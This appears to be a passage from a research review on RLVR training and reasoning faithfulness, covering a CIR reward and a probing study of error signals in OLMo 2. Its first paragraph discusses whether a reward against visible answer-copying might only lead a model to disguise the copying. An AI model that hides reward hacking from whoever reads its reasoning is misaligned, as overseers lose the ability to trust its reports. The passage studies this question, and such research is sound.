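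Rewarding a high CIR is close to penalising a high TRACE score, which Wang and colleagues expect to backfire. Yu and colleagues found more task-specific intermediate steps in the reasoning after training with the CIR reward, so the model seems to have done more than delay its answer. But their prompts contained no leaked answers, so the model had no copying to hide. Adding the CIR reward to training on prompts that leak the answer would test whether the reward discourages copying or only leads the model to disguise it.

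### Error signals inside the model

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined whether RLVR changed how a model internally represents reasoning errors. They studied 13 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 58.0% at the first checkpoint to 61.3% at the last.

Researchers inserted an error into an early step of correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell correct solutions from altered ones using the model's internal activations at a later step that depended on the error. For this kind of error, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, with no clear trend. Results were similarly flat for two other kinds of error.

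A probe for distinguishing early checkpoints from late ones had an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, so the method could detect some changes, but the probe was close to chance on the intermediate reasoning. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

The title claims more than the experiment supports. A probe can detect an error signal that the model never uses, so a flat probe score doesn't show whether the answer came to depend more on the reasoning. Accuracy also rose only slightly, which left little change to explain. The first checkpoint was from step 200, so the experiment would have missed any earlier change, and Xiong and colleagues found the largest gains in disclosure within the first 300 steps.
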